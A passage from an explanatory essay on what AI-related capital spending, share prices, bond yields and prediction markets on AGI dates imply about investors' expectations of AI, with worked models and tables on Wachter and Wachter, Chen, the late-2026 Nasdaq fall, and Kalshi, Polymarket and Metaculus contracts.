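In their model, a company keeps buying equipment until the last dollar spent earns just enough to cover wear and the return investors want. If AI becomes *m* times as productive, companies want *m* times as much equipment. Wachter and Wachter assume that equipment loses a quarter of its value each year and that spending in 2022 only replaced what had worn out. The companies therefore owned equipment worth 155 ÷ 0.25 = $620 billion. From 2024 to 2027 they had to cover a year of wear on the old equipment, expand to the new level, and then replace a quarter of the larger stock in each of the next three years. Their spending over the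 four years comes to $2,452 billion, so

620 × (0.25 + (m − 1) + 3 × 0.25 × m) = 2,452,

which gives m ≈ 2.7. The managers are behaving as if the AI part of the economy had become 2.7 times as productive.

That increase alone would add about five percentage points to American GDP by 2030. Working from the tasks AI can do, the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that it would raise productivity by only about 0.7 points over ten years. Wachter and Wachter's highest figure is an extra 58 points of GDP by 2030, with AI making up 39% of the economy, which requires two further jumps of the same size in 2029 and 2030. They gave each jump a 50% probability because that represents the greatest possible uncertainty. The companies' spending is evidence for the five-point gain but doesn't directly support that probability, so the 58-point figure mostly reflects an assumption.

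Even the figure of 2.7 depends on spending that hasn't happened. No company had issued official guidance for 2027, which makes up 44% of the total. If spending in 2027 only matched 2026, *m* would fall to about 2.4.

Wachter and Wachter use share prices to infer what investors expect after 2030. In May 2026 the S&P 500's dividends were 1.06% of its price. They estimated that investors wanted a real return of about 8%, based on a 2.7% yield on long-term TIPS and an assumed 5% for the risk of owning shares. Since the dividend yield equals the required return minus dividend growth, dividends would have to grow by about 7% a year, which in their model corresponds to a 4% yearly chance of another jump. The calculation is fragile, because assuming 4% for risk instead of 5% would lower the implied growth by a full point. American companies also buy back shares, which makes dividends per share grow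 faster than total profits, so some of the 7% doesn't require faster economic growth.

Their model may also help explain why bond yields are modest. It includes a good chance of very rapid growth, but also a lot of uncertainty. As a result, the safe interest rate rises by only about half a percentage point, while the extra return that investors want from shares rises by about three percentage points. If the model is right, bond yields like those of 2026 don't rule out a large AI boom, though they are hard to reconcile with a high chance of one within two years.

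The companies may be spending too much. Wachter and Wachter point to the late 1990s, when telecommunications companies laid far more fibre-optic cable than customers wanted. A race in which the winner takes most of the market can lead every company to build as if it will win. To test this, they assumed that each company expects to be the only survivor, and still found large productivity gains, from 2.0 times for Amazon to 6.1 times for Oracle. But shareholders don't seem to share Oracle's optimism. On 4 December its shares fell to their lowest in more than three years, according to The Straits Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026).

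The spending also falls well short of what AI companies' leaders describe. Dario Amodei has written of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", which Wachter and Wachter interpret as 300 million extra workers producing $52 trillion a year. This is about 22 times what the AI sector would produce after the first jump. Reaching that output would take three more jumps, one more than their most extreme scenario allows.

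### AI shares as insurance

*Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) suggests that people may buy AI shares as insurance against losing their income to AI, so high prices for those shares don't have to mean that investors are optimistic. Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, wrote an outline and a set of tests, and AI agents produced most of the paper. Chen warns that the paper's proposition about households blocking AI development is wrong as written, but the result about share prices doesn't depend on it.

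Chen's model has a small chance each year of a "singularity", a sudden improvement in AI that makes the economy 50% larger but halves the share that goes to ordinary investors. This leaves them with 0.5 × 1.5 = 75% of what they had. With risk aversion of 4, an extra dollar is then worth 0.75⁻⁴ ≈ 3.2 times as much to them as before. AI companies' dividends also more than triple, while other companies' dividends rise by only 20%. Because AI shares pay most when investors most need the money, investors will pay a high price for them in normal times.

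| Yearly chance of a singularity | Chance that it kills everyone | Price of AI shares (multiple of dividend) | Price of other shares (multiple of dividend) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0% | 10.4 | 9.8 |
| 0.5% | 0% | 15.5 | 11.1 |
| 1% | 0% | 26.5 | 13.3 |
| 1% | 20% | 20.5 | 12.0 |

A yearly chance of 1%, or about 10% over a decade, is enough to make AI shares twice as expensive as others relative to their dividends. Someone who overlooked that investors buy AI shares as insurance would infer a much higher probability from the same prices. The risk of extinction narrows the valuation gap between AI shares and others, because investors would not be alive to benefit from the insurance.

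Chen's explanation works only if AI companies keep their profits after the event, which competition or confiscation could prevent, and if the people who set share prices are among the losers. In Maresca's model of interest rates, shareholders instead gain from AI and see their shares as a gamble, so they want a much higher return for holding them. Which model is more realistic depends on whether the typical investor lives mainly on wages or on wealth. Share ownership in the United States is heavily concentrated among the rich, so Chen's explanation is possible but probably not the main reason for high AI valuations.

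In Chen's model, the insurance is expensive partly because ordinary investors can't buy shares in private AI companies. Anthropic's listing gives them another way to insure themselves, which should slightly lower the premium on older AI shares. Too much else happened in November for anyone to detect that effect.

### Companies whose work AI can do

If investors expect AI to replace office workers, the shares of companies that employ them should move. *Generative AI and Firm Values* (Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang, 2023) treated each job as a set of tasks and estimated how many of a company's tasks generative AI could affect. In the two weeks after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, a portfolio that bought companies with highly exposed workforces and bet against those with little exposure gained 5%. An earlier version, *The Labor Impact of Generative AI on Firm Values* (Eisfeldt, Schubert and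 colleagues, 2024), put the gain at 0.44% a day.

Investors therefore seem to have treated exposure to AI as good news for employers. The effect was stronger at companies with more data, and it was separate from any effect of AI on what the companies sell. Eisfeldt and colleagues distinguished a job's core tasks from its supplementary ones, since AI that does only the supplementary tasks is more likely to help workers than replace them. Companies' later hiring and profits were more consistent with AI replacing workers than helping them.

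A 5% gain implies very little automation. A hypothetical company with $100 in sales might pay exposed workers $40 and make $10 in profit. To raise its profit by 5%, or 50 cents, it would need to permanently save only 1.25% of that pay. Investors may have expected larger savings but assumed that competition would force companies to pass most of them on to customers. Two weeks around a single event is also a small sample, although betting against the less exposed companies removes market-wide movements.

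In a talk published by the Atlanta Fed (2026), one of the researchers distinguished between exposure to AI, adoption of AI, and the economic value AI creates. A share price combines investors' guesses about all three. A company with many exposed workers can gain little if it adopts AI slowly, or if its competitors adopt it just as fast.

AI threatens the revenue of software companies, because many of them charge customers for each employee who uses their product and would have fewer users if customers employed fewer office workers. AI also makes it easier for customers to build their own software. Software shares fell heavily in early February 2026, when Anthropic released tools for legal and other office work. Later that month Citrini Research, an investment research firm, published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*. It describes a scenario, written as if from June 2028, in which AI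 replaces so many office workers that unemployment passes 10% and consumer spending collapses. Shares in several of the software, payment and delivery companies it discussed fell on the next trading day.

The scenario contained an argument but almost no new data. If prices already reflected all public information, it should have had little effect. The reaction suggests that many investors hadn't thought through what rapid displacement would do to these companies, or that they sold because they expected others to sell.

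Even a large fall in a software company's share price can be consistent with slow automation. The company in the earlier example, with r at 9% and g at 5%, is worth 25 times its yearly payment to shareholders. The table adds a yearly chance that AI makes the company worthless.

| Yearly chance of becoming worthless | Chance within ten years | Multiple of yearly payment | Fall in value |
|---|---|---|---|
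| 0% | 0% | 25 | |
| 1% | 10% | 20 | 20% |
| 2% | 18% | 16.7 | 33% |
| 23% (an even chance within three years) | 90% | 3.7 | 85% |

A one-third fall in a company's share price may reflect less than a one-in-five chance of failure over a decade. If investors expected AI to replace most office software within about three years, the affected companies would be worth only a few years' profits.

Later falls are harder to interpret. Intuit, which makes tax and accounting software, fell 12.8% on 20 November after cutting its outlook, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks plunge as AI rout deepens* (2026). But technology shares overall fell 7.1% that day, so less than half of Intuit's fall was specific to the company or its type of business.

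### The falls of October and November 2026

The Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology companies, reached a record on 6 October. By 20 November it had fallen 18% and lost about $8.7 trillion in value, according to CNN's *Wall Street sell-off wipes out Nasdaq’s gains for the year*. Several kinds of news contributed to the fall, though many headlines called it a rout in AI shares.

In mid-October, investors worried about interest rates and demand for AI. CNA's *Nasdaq slides to near one-month low as AI rout deepens* (2026) attributed the fall on 15 October partly to fears that higher rates would hurt AI investment. A larger r in the formula would have that effect. However, ten-year Treasury yields fell over the whole week, so rates can't explain most of the fall. The Straits Times pointed to slower revenue growth at Anthropic and falling prices for the debt of CoreWeave, which rents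 out AI chips. Both are reasons to expect lower profits from AI.

At the end of October, Alphabet's shares had their worst day ever after it reported less advertising and search revenue than investors had expected. Bloomberg's *Nasdaq 100 Enters Correction as Megacap Results Amplify AI Fears* (2026) described growing impatience over when the hundreds of billions of dollars spent on AI would pay off. On 2 November the Nasdaq 100, an index of the Nasdaq's largest companies outside finance, closed more than 10% below its peak.

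Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November for reasons unrelated to AI's prospects. Comparing Nvidia with its rivals helps to separate the effect of his departure from news about AI. Nvidia's shares closed 4.3% lower that day, while those of AMD and Broadcom, which also make AI chips, rose by more than 4%, according to The Free Press Journal's *Jensen Huang Slips To 13th Position On Forbes Rich List*. Worse prospects for AI would have hurt all three. One analyst, quoted in CBS News' *Nvidia on track to lose more than $700 billion in value*, had valued Nvidia at $300 a share with Huang and 25% less, $225, without him.

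The separation isn't complete, because Nvidia helps pay for its customers' data centres. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia shares plunge nearly 10% after Jensen Huang’s exit as CEO* reported that investors feared new managers might stop this, and CoreWeave's shares fell 8.1% on the day Huang left. Such financing also makes it harder to tell how much real demand there is for chips.

On 20 November, Nvidia fell 14% after reports that American regulators were examining its accounts, but AMD, Broadcom and the memory maker Micron each fell by more than 10% too. Roughly ten percentage points of Nvidia's fall were common to chipmakers, and roughly four were specific to Nvidia. CNN also mentioned uncertainty over whether newly elected Democratic governors would slow the construction of data centres. Slower construction could delay AI profits for years without changing anyone's view of the technology.

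AI shares recovered in the last days of November, and the Nasdaq ended the month down almost 4%, according to The Straits Times' *Wall Street ends up, led by rebounding Alphabet, other AI stocks*. Nvidia had by then reinstated Huang. On 4 December the shares fell again on reports that Nvidia would delay a quarterly filing and that OpenAI was behind its own fourth-quarter revenue targets. The OpenAI report visibly affected SoftBank, one of OpenAI's early investors, whose shares went from a gain of 15% to a loss of 7% within the day's trading in Tokyo, according to Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026). Because the shares changed direction within hours, this is better evidence than most that news about AI revenue moves share prices. The Nasdaq closed about 12% below its October record.

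None of these reports suggested AI had stopped improving. On 5 November, METR published its finding that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled. Five days later, in the middle of the fall in AI shares, the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts earlier. Investors could have believed both METR and the AI Futures Project and still sold, because a better model doesn't guarantee a profit for the company that builds it or the company that supplies the chips.

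### Prices that would tell AGI from an ordinary boom

A high price for Nvidia or Anthropic is consistent with both AGI in 2028 and a profitable technology that spreads over 20 years. Comparing several prices is more informative, because the two futures would affect other companies and bonds differently.

| Price | Profitable but ordinary technology | AGI that soon transforms the economy |
|---|---|---|
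| Shares in AI developers | High | Very high, unless competition, governments or catastrophe take the profits |
| Software sold per office worker | Somewhat lower | A few times yearly profit |
| Companies with many office workers | Slightly higher | Much higher if they keep the savings, much lower if new AI companies undercut them |
| Two-year real yield | Little changed | Several percentage points higher |

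Software shares and two-year real yields are the most useful of these measures because interpreting them doesn't require guessing which AI company will win, and they should react within a few years of the date in question. Two-year yields may not reflect AGI if investors expect it to reach the economy slowly, and software shares can fall because programming has become cheap, even if office workers keep their jobs.

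The direction in which prices move on a single day is also evidence of what investors expect. News that made AGI seem much closer should raise shares in the leading AI developers, lower shares in software companies that charge per worker, and raise short-term real yields. On 20 November, Anthropic fell 8.5%, Intuit also fell, and the ten-year Treasury yield dropped by as much as 14 basis points. Investors would have made these trades if they feared that the AI boom would end. The February falls are more consistent with AI displacing work, because software companies lost value when AI became more useful. But investors who expected only cheaper software would have sold the same shares.

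## Markets that bet directly on AGI dates

In prediction markets, people can bet directly on when AGI will arrive. Observers can therefore infer AI timelines without guessing how AGI would affect interest rates and profits, as they have to when they use bonds and shares. But the people who write the bets have to decide what counts as AGI, and few traders have bet much money.

### From a price to a probability

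A typical contract pays $1 if an event happens by a deadline and nothing if it doesn't. On Polymarket's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027?*, "Yes" costs 14 cents, which the site presents as a 14% chance. Anyone who thinks the chance is higher can expect to profit by buying "Yes", and anyone who thinks it is lower can buy "No" for 86 cents. The price settles where the money on the two sides balances, and traders can sell at any time before the outcome is known.

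Contracts with several deadlines give a rough timeline. The crypto wallet Solflare lists contracts from Kalshi, Polymarket's main rival. In April 2026, Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* gave a 15% chance that OpenAI would announce AGI before 2027, 26% before 2028 and 44% before 2030. These figures imply an 11% chance of an announcement in 2027, an 18% chance in 2028 or 2029, and a 56% chance that it comes in 2030 or later, if at all.

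These prices imply a higher annual rate for an OpenAI announcement in 2026 than in the following three years, which is strange because AI should be more advanced by then. The 15% chance for the last eight and a half months of 2026 is a rate of about 20% a year. If OpenAI made no announcement in 2026, the chance of one in 2027 would be 11 ÷ 85, or 13%, and the rate for the following two years is also about 13% a year. Late in 2025, Kalshi and Polymarket had given 11–15% for the whole of 2026, according to The Information, so the price hadn't fallen even though more than a quarter of the year had passed. Traders may have found the new models impressive, or they may have overpaid for a long shot.

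Kalshi, an American exchange, and Polymarket, which long operated offshore, both use real money. Manifold uses play money. Metaculus, whose dates Andrews and Farboodi used to sort model releases, has no trading. Its users enter a probability or a range of dates, and the site combines these forecasts, giving recent ones more weight.

Metaculus awards points for accuracy using logarithmic scores. In the simplest version, a forecaster who enters a probability *q* scores ln *q* if the event happens and ln(1 − *q*) if it doesn't. Someone who believes the chance is 30% expects a score of −0.61 from entering 30%, −0.69 from entering 50% and −0.76 from entering 10%, so forecasters expect to score highest by entering what they believe. They don't have to lock up money, but a forecaster with excellent evidence can't move the result by staking more.

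### An announcement or a set of tests

Kalshi's contract pays people who bet "Yes" if OpenAI announces that it has achieved AGI, and OpenAI is the source used to settle the contract. OpenAI doesn't have to meet any standard for AGI. If Anthropic built AGI first and OpenAI announced nothing, people who bet "Yes" would lose.

Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) instead requires one system that can do all of the following:

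- pass a two-hour Turing test, using text, images and audio, with judges who are trying to expose it
- assemble a detailed model car from written instructions, given suitable robot hardware
- average at least 90% on a broad set of exam questions, with at least 75% in every subject
- solve at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems on the first attempt

Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) has easier criteria, with no robot test. The system must pass a Turing test like the one a now-defunct chatbot contest used, score 90% on puzzles about what pronouns refer to, match a good student on the SAT's math section, and explore every room of the first level of the old video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play.

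The reference site Longterm Wiki keeps copies of both Metaculus forecasts. The table sets them beside the market prices.

| Event | Date read | Forecast | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI announces AGI (Kalshi) | April 2026 | 26% before 2028, 44% before 2030 | |
| Weakly general AI (Metaculus) | Early 2026 | Median April 2028 | About 1,700 |
| General AI (Metaculus) | 15 March 2026 | Median September 2032 | About 1,800 |
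| General AI, same criteria (Manifold) | April 2026 | Average 2036 | 23 |

Changing the tests moves the Metaculus median by almost four and a half years. On Kalshi, the implied chance of the announcement would pass 50% in late 2030, between the two Metaculus medians, if it kept growing at 13% a year. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel used a much stricter definition and had a median of 2050, assuming AGI arrives this century. Different people answered these questions, so the definition doesn't explain every gap. But without the criteria, "the market's date for AGI" could mean almost any year from 2028 to 2050.

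Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* uses the same criteria as Metaculus but gives a later year. This is partly because Manifold reports an average, and a small chance of a date near 2100 moves an average much more than a median.

The Metaculus forecasts also cover a wide range of dates. In August 2025, when the median for general AI was July 2032, the middle half of the probability ran from November 2027 to December 2041. In February 2026 the forecasters gave general AI a 25% chance of arriving by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*. Both dates were two years later than they had been a year earlier.

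80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, also criticises the definition. It says the definition is too strict for anyone interested in office work, because it requires building a model car, and too lenient because it includes no month-long projects and no test of original ideas. Current models can probably pass the knowledge and programming tests already. On Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, seven traders give a 76% chance that the first system to meet the criteria won't deserve to be called AGI. The question's creator will settle it based on whether they feel comfortable calling the system AGI.

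The easier question has a different problem. It requires a system trained on fewer than ten SAT exams, and a model trained on much of the internet has almost certainly been trained on more. Someone may have to build or test a system specially to meet the criteria, so forecasters must also guess whether anyone will do so. In July 2025 they gave a one-in-four chance that a system would meet the criteria by the end of that year. By early 2026 their median had moved from May 2027 to April 2028. AI had improved a great deal in between, so the delay is weak evidence of how capable models had become.

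A forecast that doesn't define AGI avoids these problems, but it can't be scored. The last of the nine predictions for the next 12 months in the *State of AI Report*, which the investor Nathan Benaich published in October 2026, was "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in the Korean article *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, points out that it was the only one without a definition. The report does grade its past predictions, and it marked two of the previous year's ten as right, five as partly right and three as wrong. Its rule is that a prediction with several conditions must meet all of them.

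### What METR's study could have moved

On 5 November 2026, METR published its finding that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled. All the odds above are from before June, so they can't show how traders reacted to the finding. Lifland and colleagues revised their forecast dates sharply within days, but those are the views of a few forecasters with no money at stake.

The best-known contracts would have been a poor test of the study anyway. METR examined Anthropic, while the Polymarket contract covers only OpenAI and had eight weeks left to run, so a trader could have believed the study and still not changed the price they would pay. Kalshi's contracts for 2028 and 2030 had longer left to run, but they also depend on what OpenAI chooses to announce. The Metaculus question on general AI covers every company, but it includes a robot test, and METR studied the pace of AI research. The most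 suitable contract would pay if any company had an AI that could replace its human researchers, but an outsider would struggle to verify that.

### Money tied up for years

Suppose a trader thinks there is a 40% chance that AGI will arrive within five years, and a contract pays $1 at the end of that time if it does. The contract is worth 40 cents on average, but only in five years. If the trader can earn 5% a year elsewhere, roughly the yield on ten-year Treasury bonds in December 2026, the most they should pay today is

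40 ÷ 1.05⁵ = 31.3 cents.

Someone who read that price as a probability would infer 31% when the buyer believed 40%. Kalshi's price was 44 cents in April 2026, with about three years and eight months left, and the same correction gives a probability of about 53%. The correction is smaller if "Yes" pays as soon as OpenAI makes its announcement.

The wait also discourages people from betting against AGI. The same trader thinks "No" has a 60% chance of paying, so they should offer at most 60 ÷ 1.05⁵ = 47 cents for it. The two sides of a bet together cost $1, so "No" is that low only when "Yes" costs at least 53 cents. When "Yes" costs between 31 and 53 cents, the trader does better by leaving the money in bonds.

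| Years until payment | Highest price for "Yes" | Highest price for "No" | "Yes" prices at which the trader stays out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38 cents | 57 cents | 38–43 cents |
| 3 | 35 cents | 52 cents | 35–48 cents |
| 5 | 31 cents | 47 cents | 31–53 cents |
| 10 | 25 cents | 37 cents | 25–63 cents |

A long-dated price can therefore be wrong by ten points or more without giving anyone a reason to correct it. If most traders are patient buyers of "Yes" who expect to sell at a higher price, the price can stay too high, but if they want bond-like returns, it will be too low.

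Overpriced long shots are especially hard to correct. If "Yes" on a five-year contract costs 14 cents but the true chance is 5%, a trader who buys "No" pays 86 cents for something worth 95 cents on average. That is a gain of 10.5% over five years, or only 2% a year. On a one-year contract, the same trade would earn 10.5% in a year, so traders would probably correct the price.

Kalshi requires traders to deposit the full amount they could lose, which may be one of the limits on its growth, according to UA.News' *На платформі прогнозних ринків Kalshi обсяги інституційних торгів зросли на 4 124%*, a Ukrainian article based on Fortune's reporting. An exchange can remove most of the distortion by paying interest on these deposits at the rate traders could earn elsewhere. Metaculus avoids the distortion altogether, but its users have a long wait for their points, as its general AI question is scheduled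 to close in December 2199.

### Small stakes and inside knowledge

By June 2026, 504 traders had exchanged about $78,000 on Polymarket's AGI contract, according to Struct, which tracks Polymarket data. A contract on whether Anthropic would have the best AI model at the end of June had drawn $1.82 million, 23 times as much. In January, Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* noted that a contract on how many times Elon Musk would tweet in a week had drawn $686,000.

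Standing offers to trade on the AGI contract totaled only $9,139. A trader who was certain that OpenAI would announce nothing could have won at most that much from them, too little to pay a professional to study the question for long. One person with a few thousand dollars could have moved the price, so if the odds had jumped three points after METR's study, it would have been hard to tell whether many traders had changed their minds or only one.

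Prediction markets as a whole have plenty of money. The Nation's *How Prediction Markets Are Taking Control of Everything* reported that traders exchanged over $20 billion on them in January 2026, up from $1.2 billion a month about a year before. In October, institutions alone traded $26.3 billion on Kalshi. But sports bets and combination bets made up about 85% of Kalshi's volume in the 30 days to 20 November, and financial and economic contracts less than 1%. The economist Eric Zitzewitz told Fortune that some of the institutions make money from small traders' mistakes, such as overestimating unlikely outcomes. The 2026 AGI contract may have stayed near 15% because the market is so small that professionals have little to gain from correcting these mistakes.

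A contract on a company's announcement also favours the employees who will write it. The Information reported that AI companies have been trying to stop employees from betting on confidential information. One Polymarket account that bet $33,000 on the removal of Venezuela's president ended up with $400,000 after American forces seized him in January. Astral Codex Ten argues that insider trading hurts other traders but makes prices more accurate. In AGI markets, though, it might improve accuracy only in the days or weeks before an announcement, because OpenAI's staff know whether the company is planning one this month but can't know what it will announce in 2029.

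### Who decides that AGI has arrived

Nvidia's Jensen Huang declared in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, after OpenAI unveiled GPT-6 Astra (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*). It was his second such declaration of the year. Financial markets didn't react, according to Roytburg (2026, *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*). Huang doesn't speak for OpenAI, so his declaration couldn't settle either contract.

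TechSpot reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also thinks AGI is already here. Polymarket's contract pays if OpenAI "or an official representative of the company" announces that it has created AGI, and a consensus of credible reporting can count as evidence. Holders of "Yes" could argue that a public remark by the company's president qualifies, while holders of "No" could reply that an opinion isn't an announcement. Kalshi's rule mentions only OpenAI, so the same remark could settle one contract and not the other. Prices therefore partly reflect how traders expect such remarks to be interpreted under each contract's rules.

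Disputes of this kind have already cost traders money. Kalshi took $54 million in bets on when Ali Khamenei would stop being Iran's leader. After air strikes killed him in February 2026, the company said it didn't allow betting on death, cancelled the bets and refunded the stakes, so traders who had been right won nothing. In March, people who had bet on Polymarket about an Iranian missile attack pressed an Israeli reporter to change his account of it, and one threatened his life. Astral Codex Ten said in January that the sites had handled disputes about as well as possible. By November, its *The AI Forecasting Agenda* was complaining that people constantly game the criteria, on Metaculus as well as on the markets.

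Detailed tests leave less room for argument, but as the SAT rule shows, they can go out of date or measure the wrong thing. A contract that relies on an announcement will usually stay easy to settle, but it measures OpenAI's choice of words as well as its technology.

### Winning when money is worthless

As with bets on higher interest rates, the winner of a bet on AGI may have no use for the money. Suppose a trader puts the chance of AGI before the deadline at 30%, and thinks that in a third of those cases money will be worthless by the time the contract pays. "Yes" then pays useful money with a probability of 20%, and "No" with a probability of 70%. Ignoring interest, the trader is indifferent between them when "Yes" costs

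20 ÷ (20 + 70) = 22 cents.

If money would be worthless in two thirds of the cases where AGI arrives, the price would fall to 10 ÷ (10 + 70), or 12.5 cents, even though the trader still puts the chance of AGI at 30%.

This distortion is largest for people with the shortest timelines. In a post that thezvi quotes, Lifland wrote after METR's study that he was very worried humanity might lose control of its future within three to 12 months. Someone with that fear has little reason to lock up savings until 2030 to win a bet about AGI, so their view hardly affects the price. They could still buy a contract that pays early, or one they expect to sell at a profit once others become worried too.

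Money would probably still be useful when OpenAI announced AGI, so the risk of worthless winnings should affect contracts on that announcement less than a bet on superintelligence. Metaculus forecasters stake no money, but they have a similar problem because points would be as useless as dollars after a catastrophe.
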